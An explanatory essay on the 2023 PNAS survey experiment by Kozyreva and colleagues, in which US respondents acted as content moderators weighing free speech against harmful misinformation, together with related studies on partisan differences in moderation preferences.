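# Free Speech or Removing Harmful Misinformation: The 2023 Survey Experiment by Kozyreva, Hertwig and Co-authors

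## The dilemma and how the experiment posed it

*Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, by Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues, reports a survey experiment in which 2,564 people in the United States acted as content moderators. It appeared in PNAS (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences) in February 2023. Content moderation means a platform's decisions to remove, label or limit posts and to penalize the accounts behind them. The posts in the experiment contained harmful misinformation, which is false or misleading content that can cause harm but is usually legal to post. Participants chose to remove the posts in about two thirds of the cases they judged.

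Anastasia Kozyreva, a research scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, led the study. Her co-authors Stefan Herzog, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and Ralph Hertwig worked at the same institute, where Hertwig, a psychologist of judgment and decision-making, directs the Center for Adaptive Rationality. The other three co-authors were the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky at Bristol, the internet law scholar Mark Leiser at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, and the political scientist Jason Reifler at Exeter, who was corresponding author. The Volkswagen Foundation funded the study. In the Max Planck Institute's press release, *Free speech vs. harmful misinformation* (2023), Kozyreva complained that arguments about moderation "often run hot" with little evidence behind them. Hertwig added that dealing with these conflicts properly requires knowing how people handle the dilemmas.

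### The case for removal and the case against

Platforms can easily decide to remove posts that sell illegal drugs or promote terrorism, because both are against the law. But Holocaust denial is legal in the United States, and so, usually, is claiming that vaccines cause infertility, so platforms have to decide for themselves whether to remove such posts. For years the large companies mostly avoided these decisions. In 2020, Meta and Twitter banned Holocaust denial, and most global platforms promised to remove or limit falsehoods about COVID-19. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, most of the major platforms suspended Donald Trump's accounts. Kozyreva and colleagues treat choices like these as moral dilemmas in the philosophical sense, meaning that a person ought to do each of two things but cannot do both.

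Their case for removal begins with John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows society to restrict a person's liberty in order to prevent harm to others. They argue that it can justify limits on speech where the harm is direct and imminent, and they offer vaccination as an example. In the United Kingdom and the United States, exposure to misinformation lowered people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine by more than 6 percentage points, compared with exposure to factual information. They also argue from scale. Telling a friend something unfounded is a long way from broadcasting it to millions, as a guest on Joe Rogan's podcast did with discredited claims about the vaccines. So one can hold that freedom of speech does not include "freedom of reach", a phrase they take from a 2019 speech by the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. (Strictly, the argument from reach favors turning down the amplification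 of a post. It takes a further step to get to deleting it.)

One argument against removing misinformation is that whoever may punish inaccurate speech also decides what is accurate, and rulers have used that power against their opponents. In March 2022 the Russian parliament approved prison terms of up to 15 years for "fake" information about the war in Ukraine, where "fake" meant contrary to the government's position. In liberal democracies the power belongs mostly to a few unelected people at profit-driven platforms, and increasingly to the platforms' software. That software inevitably deletes some acceptable posts and misses some that break the rules. Punishment also has a chilling effect, because people who fear being punished for a mistake keep quiet about things they have every right to say. Another argument draws on the marketplace of ideas, a concept from the 1919 Supreme Court case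 *Abrams v. United States*. It holds that open competition is the best test of truth and can itself get rid of false claims.

This disagreement is partly factual. If people online reliably came to believe true claims over false ones, removal would be mostly unnecessary. Kozyreva and colleagues doubt that they do, and quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who thinks the marketplace of ideas leads many people to accept falsehoods. But the worry about power applies even if the marketplace fails, because a public that is bad at telling truth from falsehood may still do it better than a censor with a stake in the answer.

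Psychologists usually study moral conflict with the trolley problem, in which a person can save five lives by sacrificing one. Both options are measured in lives. Saving lives is a single moral requirement, and the difficulty is what one may do to meet it. A moderator weighs a threat to public health against someone's freedom to speak, and the two have no common unit. The harm a post did and the liberty lost by removing it are also hard to measure. The researchers therefore had to vary many features of a case and see which ones affected people's decisions, rather than simply raise the number of lives at stake until people switched.

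### What respondents saw

The study used a conjoint experiment, a survey experiment that randomly varies several features of a described case at once so that researchers can estimate the effect of each. In an ordinary survey experiment, one group might read about a famous repeat offender whose posts led to a death, and another about an obscure first offender whose posts led to nothing. The groups would probably answer differently, but researchers couldn't tell which detail was responsible. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto start from this problem in their 2014 paper *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, which set out the method now standard in political science.

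Kozyreva and colleagues built their cases from seven features, or attributes, each of which could take several values, or levels.

| Attribute | What varied |
|---|---|
| Person | Who shared the posts |
| Partisanship | That person's political side |
| Followers | The size of the audience, from under 100,000 to over 1,000,000 |
| Topic | Election denial, antivaccination, Holocaust denial or climate change denial |
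| Falseness | Misleading, or completely false |
| Pattern of behavior | First offense or repeated offense |
| Consequences | None, medium or severe, with wording to suit the topic |

They chose the four topics because major platforms already had misinformation policies on them. The last four rows of the table give 48 combinations (4 × 2 × 2 × 3), and the three account attributes multiply that by 36, for a total of 1,728 possible cases.

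Each of the 2,564 respondents judged 16 cases, four on each topic. This produced 41,024 judgments, of which 40,845 remained after the researchers dropped missing answers. There were 1,728 possible cases, so each received about 24 judgments on average, far too few to say much about any particular one. The design instead pools judgments across cases, so that every judgment of a repeat offender helps to estimate the effect of repeat offending, whatever the other details of the case.

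In one possible case, assembled from the published levels, a Republican with more than 1,000,000 followers has posted completely false claims denying the result of the 2020 presidential election. The account has posted such misinformation before. As a consequence, "a violent demonstration occurred, five people died, and 150 protesters were detained." At the medium level, the consequence would have been that "a nonviolent demonstration occurred", and at the lowest level, the posts would have had no harmful consequences. Another draw could have made the account holder a Democrat and changed nothing else.

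For Holocaust denial, the medium consequence was "several anti-Semitic attacks occurred, with no severe injuries", and in the severe version the attacks injured two people and killed one. The severe version for the election topic had five deaths, so "severe" is a rank within each topic and not a fixed amount of harm. Comparing topics therefore partly means comparing different consequences. Respondents' own ratings, which the researchers collected afterwards, did follow the intended order.

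After reading a case, the respondent answered two questions:

- "What would you do with the posts?" The options were to remove the posts or do nothing.
- "What would you do with this user's account?" The options were to suspend it indefinitely, suspend it temporarily, issue a warning or do nothing.

For most of the analysis, the researchers grouped the four account options into two categories, with either kind of suspension in one and a warning or no action in the other. The question about posts offered no middle option, such as attaching a fact-checking label or slowing a post's spread, even though the researchers recommend milder measures like these as a first line of defense. Some respondents who chose removal might well have accepted a label instead.

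The researchers also told respondents two things that real moderators have to argue about: that the posts were false or misleading, and what the posts had led to. The worry about who gets to define truth matters much less here, because the researchers had already defined it. Knowing the consequences also makes Mill's principle easier to apply than usual, since, as the authors acknowledge, it is very hard to trace a riot or a death to a particular account. An experiment on how people weigh harm against speech needs to specify the harm, so I wouldn't quite call this a flaw, but it does present the dilemma in a way that somewhat favors removal.

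Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024) later reused the format in *Illusory interparty disagreement*. In December 2023 they asked 3,357 Americans nearly the same two questions about posts containing hate speech. They avoided the word "censor", as Kozyreva's team had, so that its partisan associations would not sway the answers. They also favor conjoint designs because these designs reduce respondents' temptation to give the most respectable-looking answer.

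### Who took part

The polling company Ipsos ran the survey online between 18 October and 3 December 2021, with panelists who earn points toward rewards. It set quotas to match the US population in age, gender, education, ethnicity and region. Ipsos could not fill the quotas for Hispanics and for people without a high school education, and the final sample had too few Hispanics and too many highly educated people. It also had somewhat too few Republicans and too many independents. Republicans removed posts less often than anyone else, so having too few of them probably raised the overall removal rate a little, but it matters much less for results within each party.

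At the start, respondents had to say how many scenarios they would see. The answer, 16, was in bold on the same page, and anyone who got it wrong could not continue. This check filters out people who do not read instructions, but it does not guarantee that the remaining respondents were still reading carefully at the sixteenth scenario.

Before seeing the cases, respondents gave their political views and said which mattered more to them if they absolutely had to choose, protecting freedom of expression or preventing disinformation from spreading. They answered that second question again at the end. After the cases, they rated the truth of a statement on each topic, such as the claim that the 2020 election "was stolen from Donald Trump". Because the ratings came after the cases, they could not influence anyone's moderation decisions, but reading sixteen cases about misinformation could have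 influenced the ratings.

The researchers preregistered the study, filing their plan and full questionnaire in a public registry, the Open Science Framework. Preregistration makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the flattering ones. The plan included a calculation of how many respondents they needed to detect effects of 5 percentage points within a single topic and 2 points across all four topics together. They departed from the plan by using a different statistics package, and they moved some planned analyses to an appendix. They report that nothing in the appendix changes the conclusions.

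### How to read the estimates

The study reports most of its results as marginal means and average marginal component effects (AMCEs). A marginal mean is the share of cases with a given attribute level in which respondents chose an action, averaged over all the other attributes. An AMCE is the change in the probability of an action, in percentage points, when one attribute moves from its reference level to another.

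The example below illustrates the arithmetic with an invented experiment that has only two attributes and 400 cases, 100 for each combination. Its figures are not based on the real results.

| Invented data: posts removed | First offense | Repeated offense | Marginal mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 50% |
| Severe harm | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 70% |
| Marginal mean | 55% | 65% | |

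Respondents removed the posts in 140 of the 200 cases with severe harm, so the marginal mean for severe harm is 70%. For no harm it is 100 out of 200, or 50%. With "no harm" as the reference level, the AMCE of severe harm is 70 − 50 = 20 percentage points. The same sum for repeated offenses gives 65 − 55 = 10 points. Written generally, if Y is 1 when a respondent removes the posts and 0 otherwise, and chance sets each attribute independently of the others:

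AMCE of a level = average of Y at that level − average of Y at the reference level

The 10-point effect of repeated offenses is an average. A repeat offense adds 20 points when the posts did no harm and nothing when the harm was severe, so the AMCE depends on the mix of cases. If only one case in ten involved severe harm, the same respondents would produce an AMCE of 18 points (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0). Real platforms have their own mix of cases, and effects there may differ in size from those in a survey.

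Random assignment is the reason these numbers can be called effects. If, in a platform's real records, severe harm came only from repeat offenders and harmless posts only from first offenders, an analyst would compare the 70% and 40% in opposite corners of the table and report that severe harm adds 30 points, when 10 of those points come from the offender's history. A conjoint experiment chooses the level of each feature at random. Apart from chance differences, the severe cases therefore include the same proportions of repeat offenders and large accounts as the harmless ones, and equally strict respondents judge them. Any remaining difference in removals can then be attributed to the severity of the harm.

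Two groups of respondents can have the same AMCE even when one chooses removal much more often. To use invented numbers again, if a repeated offense raised removals from 30% to 40% in one group and from 70% to 80% in another, the AMCE would be 10 points for both, although their removal rates differ by 40 points. Kozyreva and colleagues therefore also report marginal means when they compare Democrats with Republicans. The experiment did not randomly assign party, so a gap between the parties' marginal means does not show what caused it.

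## What respondents chose and what changed their minds

Respondents removed posts most often when the topic was Holocaust denial and least often when it was climate change denial, but they chose removal in more than half of the cases on every topic. Kozyreva and colleagues report these shares:

| Topic | Removed the posts | Suspended the account (temporarily or indefinitely) |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change denial | 58% | 35% |
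| Antivaccination | 66% | 44% |
| Election denial | 69% | 49% |
| Holocaust denial | 71% | 51% |

Respondents were less willing to suspend accounts than to delete posts. The most common single response to the account was a warning, which they chose in 31% to 37% of cases, depending on the topic. In the election cases, they suspended the account 49% of the time and issued a warning another 31%. They therefore acted against the account in 80% of these cases but removed the posts in only 69%, so in at least 11% they acted against the account and left the posts up. The question about posts had no mild option, and some people seem to have used a warning to the account holder as a substitute.

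### What moved the decisions

Three attributes did most of the work. The table gives their AMCEs in percentage points.

| Change in the case | Effect on removing the posts | Effect on suspending the account |
|---|---|---|
| From climate change denial to Holocaust denial | +13 | +16 |
| From no harm to severe harm | +9 | +19 |
| From first offense to repeated offense | +4 | +17 |

The topic effects are the differences between the top and bottom rows of the first table (71 − 58 and 51 − 35). Topic had the largest effect on removal, while the account's history had little effect. For suspension, all three attributes had effects of similar size. The difference makes sense, since an earlier offense is evidence about the person but very little evidence about the post.

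An AMCE gives the size of a change but not its starting point, which can be roughly estimated from the averages. Across the four topics, respondents removed posts in 66% of cases. If the three levels of harm came up equally often, a 9-point gap between none and severe implies that they removed 60% to 63% of harmless posts and 69% to 72% of posts with severe consequences, depending on where the medium level falls. Suspensions averaged 45%, and the same arithmetic gives 32% to 38% with no harm and 51% to 57% with severe harm. By history, the estimates are about 36% for first offenders and 53% for repeat offenders. On these estimates, severe harm or a previous offense turned suspension from a minority choice into a majority one, while removal was the majority choice even for harmless posts.

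The party and number of followers of the person who shared the posts made little difference, as did whether the posts were misleading or completely false. The result for followers hides some disagreement, because respondents who put free expression first were more lenient toward large accounts and the others were stricter. Every post in the experiment was at least misleading, so respondents never judged an accurate one, and the result for falseness doesn't mean that people are indifferent to truth. The ranking of the attributes also depends on how far apart the researchers set the levels of each one. Harm ranged from none to people dying, whereas falseness ranged only from misleading to completely false.

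A similar pattern appears in research on hate speech. Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues, in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, showed 2,622 Germans and Americans a total of 20,976 invented social media posts. The type and severity of the message shaped people's judgments more than the context did. (Severity there refers to the message itself, and not to what happened afterwards.)

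In Kozyreva's experiment, the researchers classed "a nonviolent demonstration occurred" as medium harm for election denial, but 69% of respondents later rated such a demonstration as not severe at all or only slightly severe. 74% rated the violent demonstration with deaths as very or extremely severe. Changing an election case from no consequences to a peaceful demonstration had no effect on removals or suspensions. On the other three topics, the medium level increased both.

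The respondents had a point, because peaceful protest is itself an exercise of free speech, even when the protesters believe something false, and deleting posts because they led to a peaceful march protects nobody from injury. The result is also mildly reassuring about the quality of the data. People who were skimming might have reacted to any consequence, but these respondents apparently read what it was.

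### Did respondents judge by consequences?

Kozyreva and colleagues think the results support a consequentialist approach to moderation. Consequentialism is the view that an action's outcomes determine whether it is right. They did not measure respondents' moral views, and they claim only that the choices are compatible with consequentialism.

The effect of severity is the best evidence for their reading. The peaceful demonstration strengthens it, because respondents stopped reacting when the supposed harm was not a harm. The small effect of falseness also fits, because a misleading claim about vaccines can put someone in hospital as easily as an outright lie, and a person who cares about outcomes has little reason to distinguish between them.

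But most removals did not depend on the outcome, since respondents removed around 60% of posts that had caused no harm, and severe harm added only 9 percentage points. A consequentialist can reply that moderators should judge a post by its likely harm, whatever the outcome. This is reasonable, but it weakens the argument from severity, because the actual outcome then matters only as evidence of how dangerous such posts are.

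The outcome also mattered about twice as much for suspensions as for removals. Suppose two people post the same falsehood to audiences of the same size, and a riot follows only one of the posts. Punishing the person whose post preceded the riot more harshly looks like blame for harm done, even though the two differed only in luck, a problem philosophers call moral luck. Respondents may also have been trying to prevent future harm, since a suspension stops the account from posting again and a riot is evidence that its posts are dangerous, but the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

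Repeated offenses raise the same difficulty. Kozyreva and colleagues compare them to character evidence in court and suggest that a record of sharing falsehoods can signal malicious intent. If respondents were punishing intent, they were not judging by outcomes alone. The researchers also offer a consequentialist explanation, that repetition exposes more people to the false claim and so multiplies the harm. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to vary what the person knew. One case could describe someone who sincerely believed every false post they shared, and another someone who shared a single lie on purpose.

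Kozyreva and colleagues cite an internal Twitter survey from 2019, in which more than 90% of an international sample supported removing misleading, altered content when someone had clearly intended it to cause certain kinds of harm. This result does not settle the issue either, because the survey question combined intent and harm.

The weak effect of followers fits poorly with the consequentialist reading. An account with over a million followers can do far more damage in the future than one with under 100,000, so its following should matter when deciding whether to let it keep posting. The effect may be weak partly because respondents already knew the consequences, so they learned nothing more about the harm done so far from the size of the audience.

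Comparisons between topics do not help much, because "severe" meant five deaths for election denial and one for Holocaust denial. Respondents still removed Holocaust denial slightly more often overall, though counting casualties would not produce that order. Perhaps they gave weight to the insult to survivors, which no list of consequences mentioned, or thought Holocaust denial more dangerous in general. The results do establish that people cared about harm, as nearly every moral theory requires.

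### Would most people remove such posts?

According to the paper's abstract, "most US citizens preferred quashing harmful misinformation over protecting free speech." The 66% average behind this statement is a share of choices, and quite different distributions of opinion could produce it. If two thirds of respondents removed the posts in all 16 of their cases and the other third never did, the average would be 67%, and most people would clearly favor removal. The average would also be 67% if one third removed the posts in all 16 cases and everyone else did so in exactly eight, but then only a third of people would have chosen removal more often than not.

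The real distribution probably lies between these, with Democrats removing most posts and Republicans close to evenly split. Respondents chose some action against the account in 80% of election cases, but the paper itself describes this figure as 80% of respondents.

The average also depends on which cases the researchers drew:

overall removal rate = sum over all types of case of (share of cases of that type × removal rate for that type)

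The removal rates come from the respondents' choices, but the researchers decided how often each topic appeared. They gave each of the four topics a quarter of the cases, a split that no real platform has. In a review of political science articles from 2014 to 2018, *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai found that 88% of conjoint experiments had the same problem, giving every level of an attribute the same probability even where this produced unrealistic combinations.

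How a study weights its profiles can change its conclusion. De la Cuesta and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment that had found that being a woman made almost no difference to a candidate for Congress (−0.09 percentage points). When they weighted the invented candidates to resemble actual members of Congress, women had a disadvantage as Republicans and an advantage as Democrats, which the original average did not show. Reweighting changes an AMCE only when attributes interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the level of another. An overall rate such as the 66% is more sensitive to weighting because it can change even without interactions.

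Changing the mix of topics alone would keep the overall removal rate between 58% and 71%, the rates for the least and most removed topics. Changing the other attributes as well widens the range. If the effects simply add up and are about the same size for every topic, respondents would remove a first offender's harmless climate misinformation about half the time, and a repeat offender's Holocaust denial with severe consequences nearly 80% of the time. So the claim of majority support holds up fairly well for these four kinds of misinformation, though respondents would be almost evenly split on the mildest cases.

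The finding is much less safe to apply to misinformation in general. The researchers picked topics on which major platforms already had rules, presumably because the platforms considered those topics unusually serious. Someone who would delete Holocaust denial might leave up a false claim about a miracle diet. The sample also had too few Republicans, which probably slightly raised the share of respondents who chose removal.

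Respondents also knew the posts' consequences, which real moderators rarely do. The reconstructed rates suggest that this knowledge had a limited effect on the average removal rate. If people treated an uncertain harm as something between no harm and severe harm, they would remove between 60% and 72% of the posts, and the actual average is in the middle of that range.

However, about five of each respondent's 16 cases would have described severe consequences. Reading repeatedly that such posts lead to attacks and deaths could make a post seem dangerous even in a case where nothing happened. Respondents would then choose removal more often at every level of harm.

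Respondents were more evenly split on the abstract question, which they answered before seeing any cases, with 47% putting freedom of expression ahead of preventing disinformation. If anything, the wording should have increased support for prevention, because "disinformation" usually means deliberate deception. Yet the same people went on to remove two thirds of the posts.

The respondents weren't necessarily contradicting themselves. Freedom of expression in the abstract covers everything a person might want to say, including criticism of the government, and someone can rank it first while thinking that a particular lie should be removed. The question about disinformation also asked for a general priority, which can have exceptions. But neither number is the public's "real" view of the dilemma. A politician could quote the first to show that Americans are split, or the second to show a mandate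 for removal.

### How people judge hateful and toxic posts

Experiments on hateful and toxic speech show how much people's answers can vary with the post. They are not about misinformation, so they cannot confirm or refute the 66% figure. One advantage is that each person judged a single post, so the percentages are shares of people.

Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues (2024), in *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media*, recruited 5,130 Americans for three experiments in 2022. The experiments used posts complaining about LGBTQ people, billionaires or a Christian driver with religious bumper stickers. Some posts contained no abuse. Others contained swearing at the target, intolerance ("Your kind is not welcome here") or a threat to hit someone. Respondents could leave the post alone, put a warning label on it, reduce how many people saw it, remove it or suspend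 the account.

Few respondents wanted the post removed. The supplementary tables to *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media* show that 68% would do nothing about the swearing and 69% about the intolerance. Even for threats of violence, only 26% chose removal or suspension, while 46% would do nothing and 28% chose a label or reduced visibility. When the threat was against LGBTQ people, 52% wanted removal or suspension, compared with 9% when it was against billionaires.

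These figures may even overstate the demand for moderation, because Republicans made up only 18% of the sample and Democrats were generally more willing to moderate. A second study, with 3,734 people and posts attacking Democrats or Republicans, had similar results. Pradel and colleagues also repeated the LGBTQ experiment two weeks after Elon Musk bought Twitter, in case the publicity had changed people's minds, and reached the same conclusions.

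Three of the same researchers later found much stronger support for removal. *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, by Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), surveyed 13,475 people in ten countries. Everyone judged the same hateful post, which called for punishing its targets and added, "We are not doing enough to rid us of those filthy animals." The researchers based it on Twitter's own example of a post that broke its rules. They varied only whether the person under attack differed from the attacker in skin color or ethnicity, gender, or sexual orientation.

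Overall, 72.4% of respondents wanted the platform to remove the post or suspend the account, and 6.9% wanted it to do nothing. The United States had the lowest support for removal or suspension, at 56.1%, compared with 82.1% in France. It also had the largest share who wanted the platform to do nothing, at 14.4%. In all ten countries, people who gave more weight to protection from harm than to free speech were more likely to want removal or suspension. The gap in support between people near opposite ends of the scale from free speech to protection from harm ranged from 11 percentage points in Slovakia to 30 in Sweden and the United States.

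Both studies offered the same five responses, so the list of options cannot explain why Americans were so much stricter in the second. The choice of targets explains much of the difference. For attacks over sexual orientation, 60% of the Americans surveyed by Theocharis and colleagues chose removal or suspension, not far above the 52% who did so for threats against LGBTQ people in the earlier study. Posts targeting billionaires and Christian truck drivers had pulled down the earlier study's average. An average across posts depends on which posts are included, and this also applies to Kozyreva's four topics.

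The ten-country survey offered five options, and about 30% of Americans chose a warning label or reduced visibility. If they could only have chosen "remove" or "do nothing", as in Kozyreva's experiment, support for removal could have been anywhere from 56% to 86%. The missing options may matter even more for misinformation than for threats. A label on a threat leaves the victim just as threatened, but a label saying that a vaccine claim is false goes some way toward preventing the harm, because the harm depends on people believing the claim.

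## Why Democrats and Republicans chose differently

The overall removal rate was 66%, but the parties chose very differently. Democrats favored removal on all four topics and left the posts up in only a small minority of cases. Republicans split almost evenly on three topics and mostly chose to leave climate change denial up. Independents fell between the two parties. Holocaust denial was the only topic on which every group chose removal more often than not.

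The share of cases each group judged allows a rough estimate of the gap between the parties. Democrats judged 47% of the cases, Republicans 33% and independents 20%, counting people who leaned toward a party as members of it. If Republicans chose to remove just under half of the posts and independents about 60%, Democrats must have removed around 80% to bring the average to 66%. On this estimate, the parties differed by about 30 percentage points, while severe harm changed the average respondent's removal rate by only 9 points.

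Republicans and Democrats nevertheless mostly agreed on what made a case worse, but they disagreed about how bad it had to be before they would delete something. There were small exceptions to this agreement. Democrats punished repeat offenders more heavily than Republicans did. Republicans, if anything, reacted more strongly to severe harm when deciding about posts, perhaps because Democrats were already removing most of the harmless ones.

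Account size also affected the parties differently. Democrats were 3 percentage points more likely to remove posts from the largest accounts than from the smallest, and 6 points more likely to suspend the account. Account size did not affect Republicans' choices. Views on free expression divided people more clearly than party did. Those who put free expression first were more lenient with large accounts, while the rest were stricter with them. Both reactions make sense, because a large audience makes a falsehood more dangerous but also makes silencing its author a bigger restriction on speech.

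Attitudes to free speech partly follow party lines. Among Republicans, 64% put free expression first, while 66% of Democrats put preventing harmful misinformation first, so about a third of each party took the other side. People acted on these priorities. Those who put free expression first generally removed half of the posts or fewer, though most of them still removed Holocaust denial.

### Disagreement about facts

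Perhaps Republicans removed fewer posts simply because more of them thought the posts were true. The ratings that respondents gave after the cases show large differences in belief:

| Belief | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the claim that the 2020 election was stolen from Trump | 84% | 32% |
| Rejected the claim that COVID-19 vaccines can cause infertility | 75% | 50% |
| Accepted that scientists overwhelmingly agree humans are the main cause of climate change | 78% | 36% |

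The researchers had described every post as misleading or false, but someone who believed the election was stolen, for example, may not have accepted that description. To check how much this mattered, Kozyreva and colleagues compared respondents with accurate beliefs on a topic to respondents whose beliefs were inaccurate or uncertain. People with accurate beliefs removed posts much more often, and this was also true among Republicans. But even among people with accurate beliefs, Republicans removed fewer posts than Democrats or independents did.

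This check is correlational, since the researchers could not assign beliefs at random. Republicans who reject the stolen-election claim are a minority of their party, and they may differ from other Republicans in education, news sources or attachment to the party. So the comparison cannot show what other Republicans would do if someone persuaded them of the facts. I suspect this selection shrinks the gap rather than creating it, because a Republican who breaks with the party over the election probably resembles Democrats in other ways. But if Republicans with accurate beliefs were less sure of them than Democrats were, some disagreement about facts would remain in the comparison and widen the gap.

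These problems largely don't arise with Holocaust denial, because the parties agreed on the facts. Only about 5% of respondents, regardless of party, rejected the statement that six million Jews died. If disagreement about facts fully explained the partisan gap, the gap should have nearly disappeared here. But Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) put it at 30 points in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, about the same as the rough estimate for all four topics together.

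### Favoring one's own side

Partisans might also protect falsehoods that help their own party. Kozyreva and colleagues expected respondents to be harsher on accounts from the other party, but found that they were not. Only independents showed a difference, suspending Democrats somewhat more often. However, a post denying the 2020 result helps Republicans whoever shares it. The experiment varied the party of the person posting, so it tested whether respondents favored accounts from their own party, not whether they protected falsehoods that helped it.

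Appel and colleagues instead varied which party the message favored. In the summer of 2021 they showed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans false political headlines and asked whether the social media company should remove them. The 18 headlines came from the fact-checking site Snopes, and nine favored each party by making the other party's politicians look bad. One said that Joe Biden had violated his own mask mandate hours after signing it. Each respondent saw one headline that favored their party and one that favored the other.

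Democrats wanted to remove 75% of the headlines that favored Republicans, but only 64% of those that favored Democrats. Republicans wanted to remove 34% of each. Appel and colleagues call the Democrats' behavior party promotion, a wish to keep misinformation online when it helps one's own side. Some of the Democrats' bias was sincere error, because they rated 25% of the pro-Democratic headlines as accurate and only 11% of the pro-Republican ones. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate step, these beliefs accounted for 62% of the bias. That leaves about 4 percentage points of apparent favoritism, assuming nothing unmeasured influenced both what people believed and what they wanted removed.

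Munzert and colleagues found clearer favoritism in their study of hate speech, which varied the political side of both the attacker and the target. Respondents who shared the target's ideology but not the attacker's judged the attack to be more hateful. The statistical model predicted that left-wing and right-wing respondents' ratings of the same exchange would differ by 10 points on a 100-point scale. The bias appeared in the American sample and in the two countries combined. The German estimate pointed the same way but was not statistically significant. Perhaps people take sides more readily when a post attacks somebody than when it makes a false claim about vaccines.

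Favoritism does not explain the party gap in support for removing misinformation. Democrats were most lenient toward headlines that helped their own side, but even for those headlines they were 30 percentage points more likely than Republicans to want removal.

### A gap in preferences

What remains is a preference gap, a difference between partisans over whether content should be removed that persists when they agree it is false. To look for one, Appel and colleagues told respondents that third-party fact-checkers had established that each headline was false. The results were as follows:

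| Response to a false headline | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The company should remove it | 69% | 34% |
| Would report it as harmful | 49% | 27% |
| Removing it would be censorship | 29% | 65% |

The researchers separated the preference gap from party promotion with a regression. With their estimates filled in, it reads:

probability of choosing removal = 0.75 × D + 0.34 × R − 0.11 × (D × own side) + 0 × (R × own side)

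D is 1 for a Democrat and 0 for a Republican, R is the reverse, and "own side" is 1 when the headline favors the respondent's party. The last two terms measure party promotion. The preference gap is the first coefficient minus the second, 0.75 − 0.34, or 41 points.

The fact-checkers' verdict did not convince everyone. Respondents rated 20% of the headlines as accurate anyway, and Republicans did so for 32% of those that favored their own party. Some disagreement about facts was therefore still mixed in with the preference gap, and Appel and colleagues tried three ways of removing it:

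- They kept only the answers of people who themselves rated the headline as inaccurate. Democrats were still almost twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed.
- They kept only eight headlines that both parties, on average, rated as inaccurate to a similar degree. The result was the same.
- They ran a mediation analysis, in which perceived accuracy accounted for only a small part of the difference between the parties.

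None of these checks is conclusive. Democrats and Republicans who recognized a headline as false may differ in other ways, and this group included everyone who called it "not very accurate", which is a fairly weak rejection. Eight headlines is a small number, and the mediation analysis again relies on an assumption that nobody can fully test. But the checks have different weaknesses, and all three support the same conclusion. Disagreement about facts seems unlikely to account for most of a gap this size.

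Research on hate speech provides some independent support. A statement such as "Women should be punched in the face" makes no factual claim that partisans could dispute. Munzert and colleagues found that right-leaning respondents rated insults and threats as less hateful than left-leaning respondents did. Republicans and supporters of the right-wing AfD in Germany were also less willing overall to sanction the posts.

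Excluding those who answered "do not know", most Republicans regarded deleting a false headline as censorship. This suggests that better fact-checking would not settle the argument, because proving to these respondents that the headline is false does not address their objection.

### Values or cues from party leaders

A preference gap could come from deeply held values. Kozyreva and colleagues suggest that Republicans may draw on a libertarian tradition that puts individual rights first, and Democrats on a modern liberalism that accepts limits on those rights for the good of society. Voters may instead adopt their party leaders' positions. In the years before these studies, Republican politicians described content removal as censorship, while Democratic politicians generally defended it. Appel and colleagues could not tell the two explanations apart. The difference matters because leaders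 can change their message within a few years, but values are much harder to change.

Past shifts in party opinion suggest that values are not the full explanation. Appel and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Lindner and Nosek in which Democrats were more protective of free speech than Republicans. Party opinion on online falsehoods has also changed quickly. According to Pew Research Center's *More Americans now say government should take steps to restrict false information*, 60% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats in 2018 put freedom of information ahead of government restrictions on false information. By the summer of 2021, 70% of Republicans did, but 65% of Democrats preferred restrictions. It is unlikely that so many Democrats changed their basic values in three years.

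But people can also apply the same values to new circumstances, and between 2018 and 2021 there had been a pandemic and an attack on the Capitol. Many Republicans also distrusted the platforms. Axios' *Most Americans think social media platforms censor political viewpoints* (2020) reported a Pew survey in which 90% of Republicans thought it at least somewhat likely that social media companies intentionally censored political views, compared with 59% of Democrats. Someone who thinks the moderators are biased has a reason to oppose removing even an obvious falsehood, since the same moderators will decide the next case.

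Appel and colleagues also suggest that Republicans may oppose removal in general partly because it hurts their side. Misinformation that favors Republicans is more common on social media, so Republicans may have concluded that moderation mostly targets them. Comparing headlines would not detect this motive, because Republicans would be equally reluctant to remove every headline.

A little experimental evidence suggests that messages can shift these choices. Before judging the hateful posts, some of Munzert's respondents read an introduction about civil liberties groups that defend free speech online. This made Americans 7 percentage points more likely to want no action from the platform, but had no detectable effect on Germans. The message did not come from a party leader, and reading one short text is very different from hearing years of political argument. Still, the 7-point effect is far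 smaller than the gap between the parties.

Who holds power also seems to matter, because partisans on both sides apparently worry more about restrictions when their opponents can impose them. Pew Research Center's *Americans remain concerned about press freedoms, but partisan views have flipped* (2025) reports that 47% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats were extremely or very concerned about restrictions on press freedom in 2024. In early 2025, after Trump returned to office, the figures were 28% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats.

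### Changes since 2021

Pew has also repeatedly asked whether the government and technology companies should take steps to restrict false information online, even if this limits freedom of information. The table combines Pew's 2021 report with *Most Americans favor restrictions on false information, violent content online* (2023) and *Support dips for U.S. government, tech companies restricting false or violent online content* (2025). Where Pew gives only the share of Republicans who put freedom of information first, the table gives an upper limit on the share who favored restrictions.

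| Favor restrictions by | 2018 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government: all adults | 39% | 48% | 55% | 51% |
| Government: Democrats | 40% | 65% | 70% | 58% |
| Government: Republicans | at most 40% | at most 30% | 39% | 43% |
| Tech companies: all adults | 56% | 59% | 65% | 60% |
| Tech companies: Democrats | not given | 76% | 81% | 73% |
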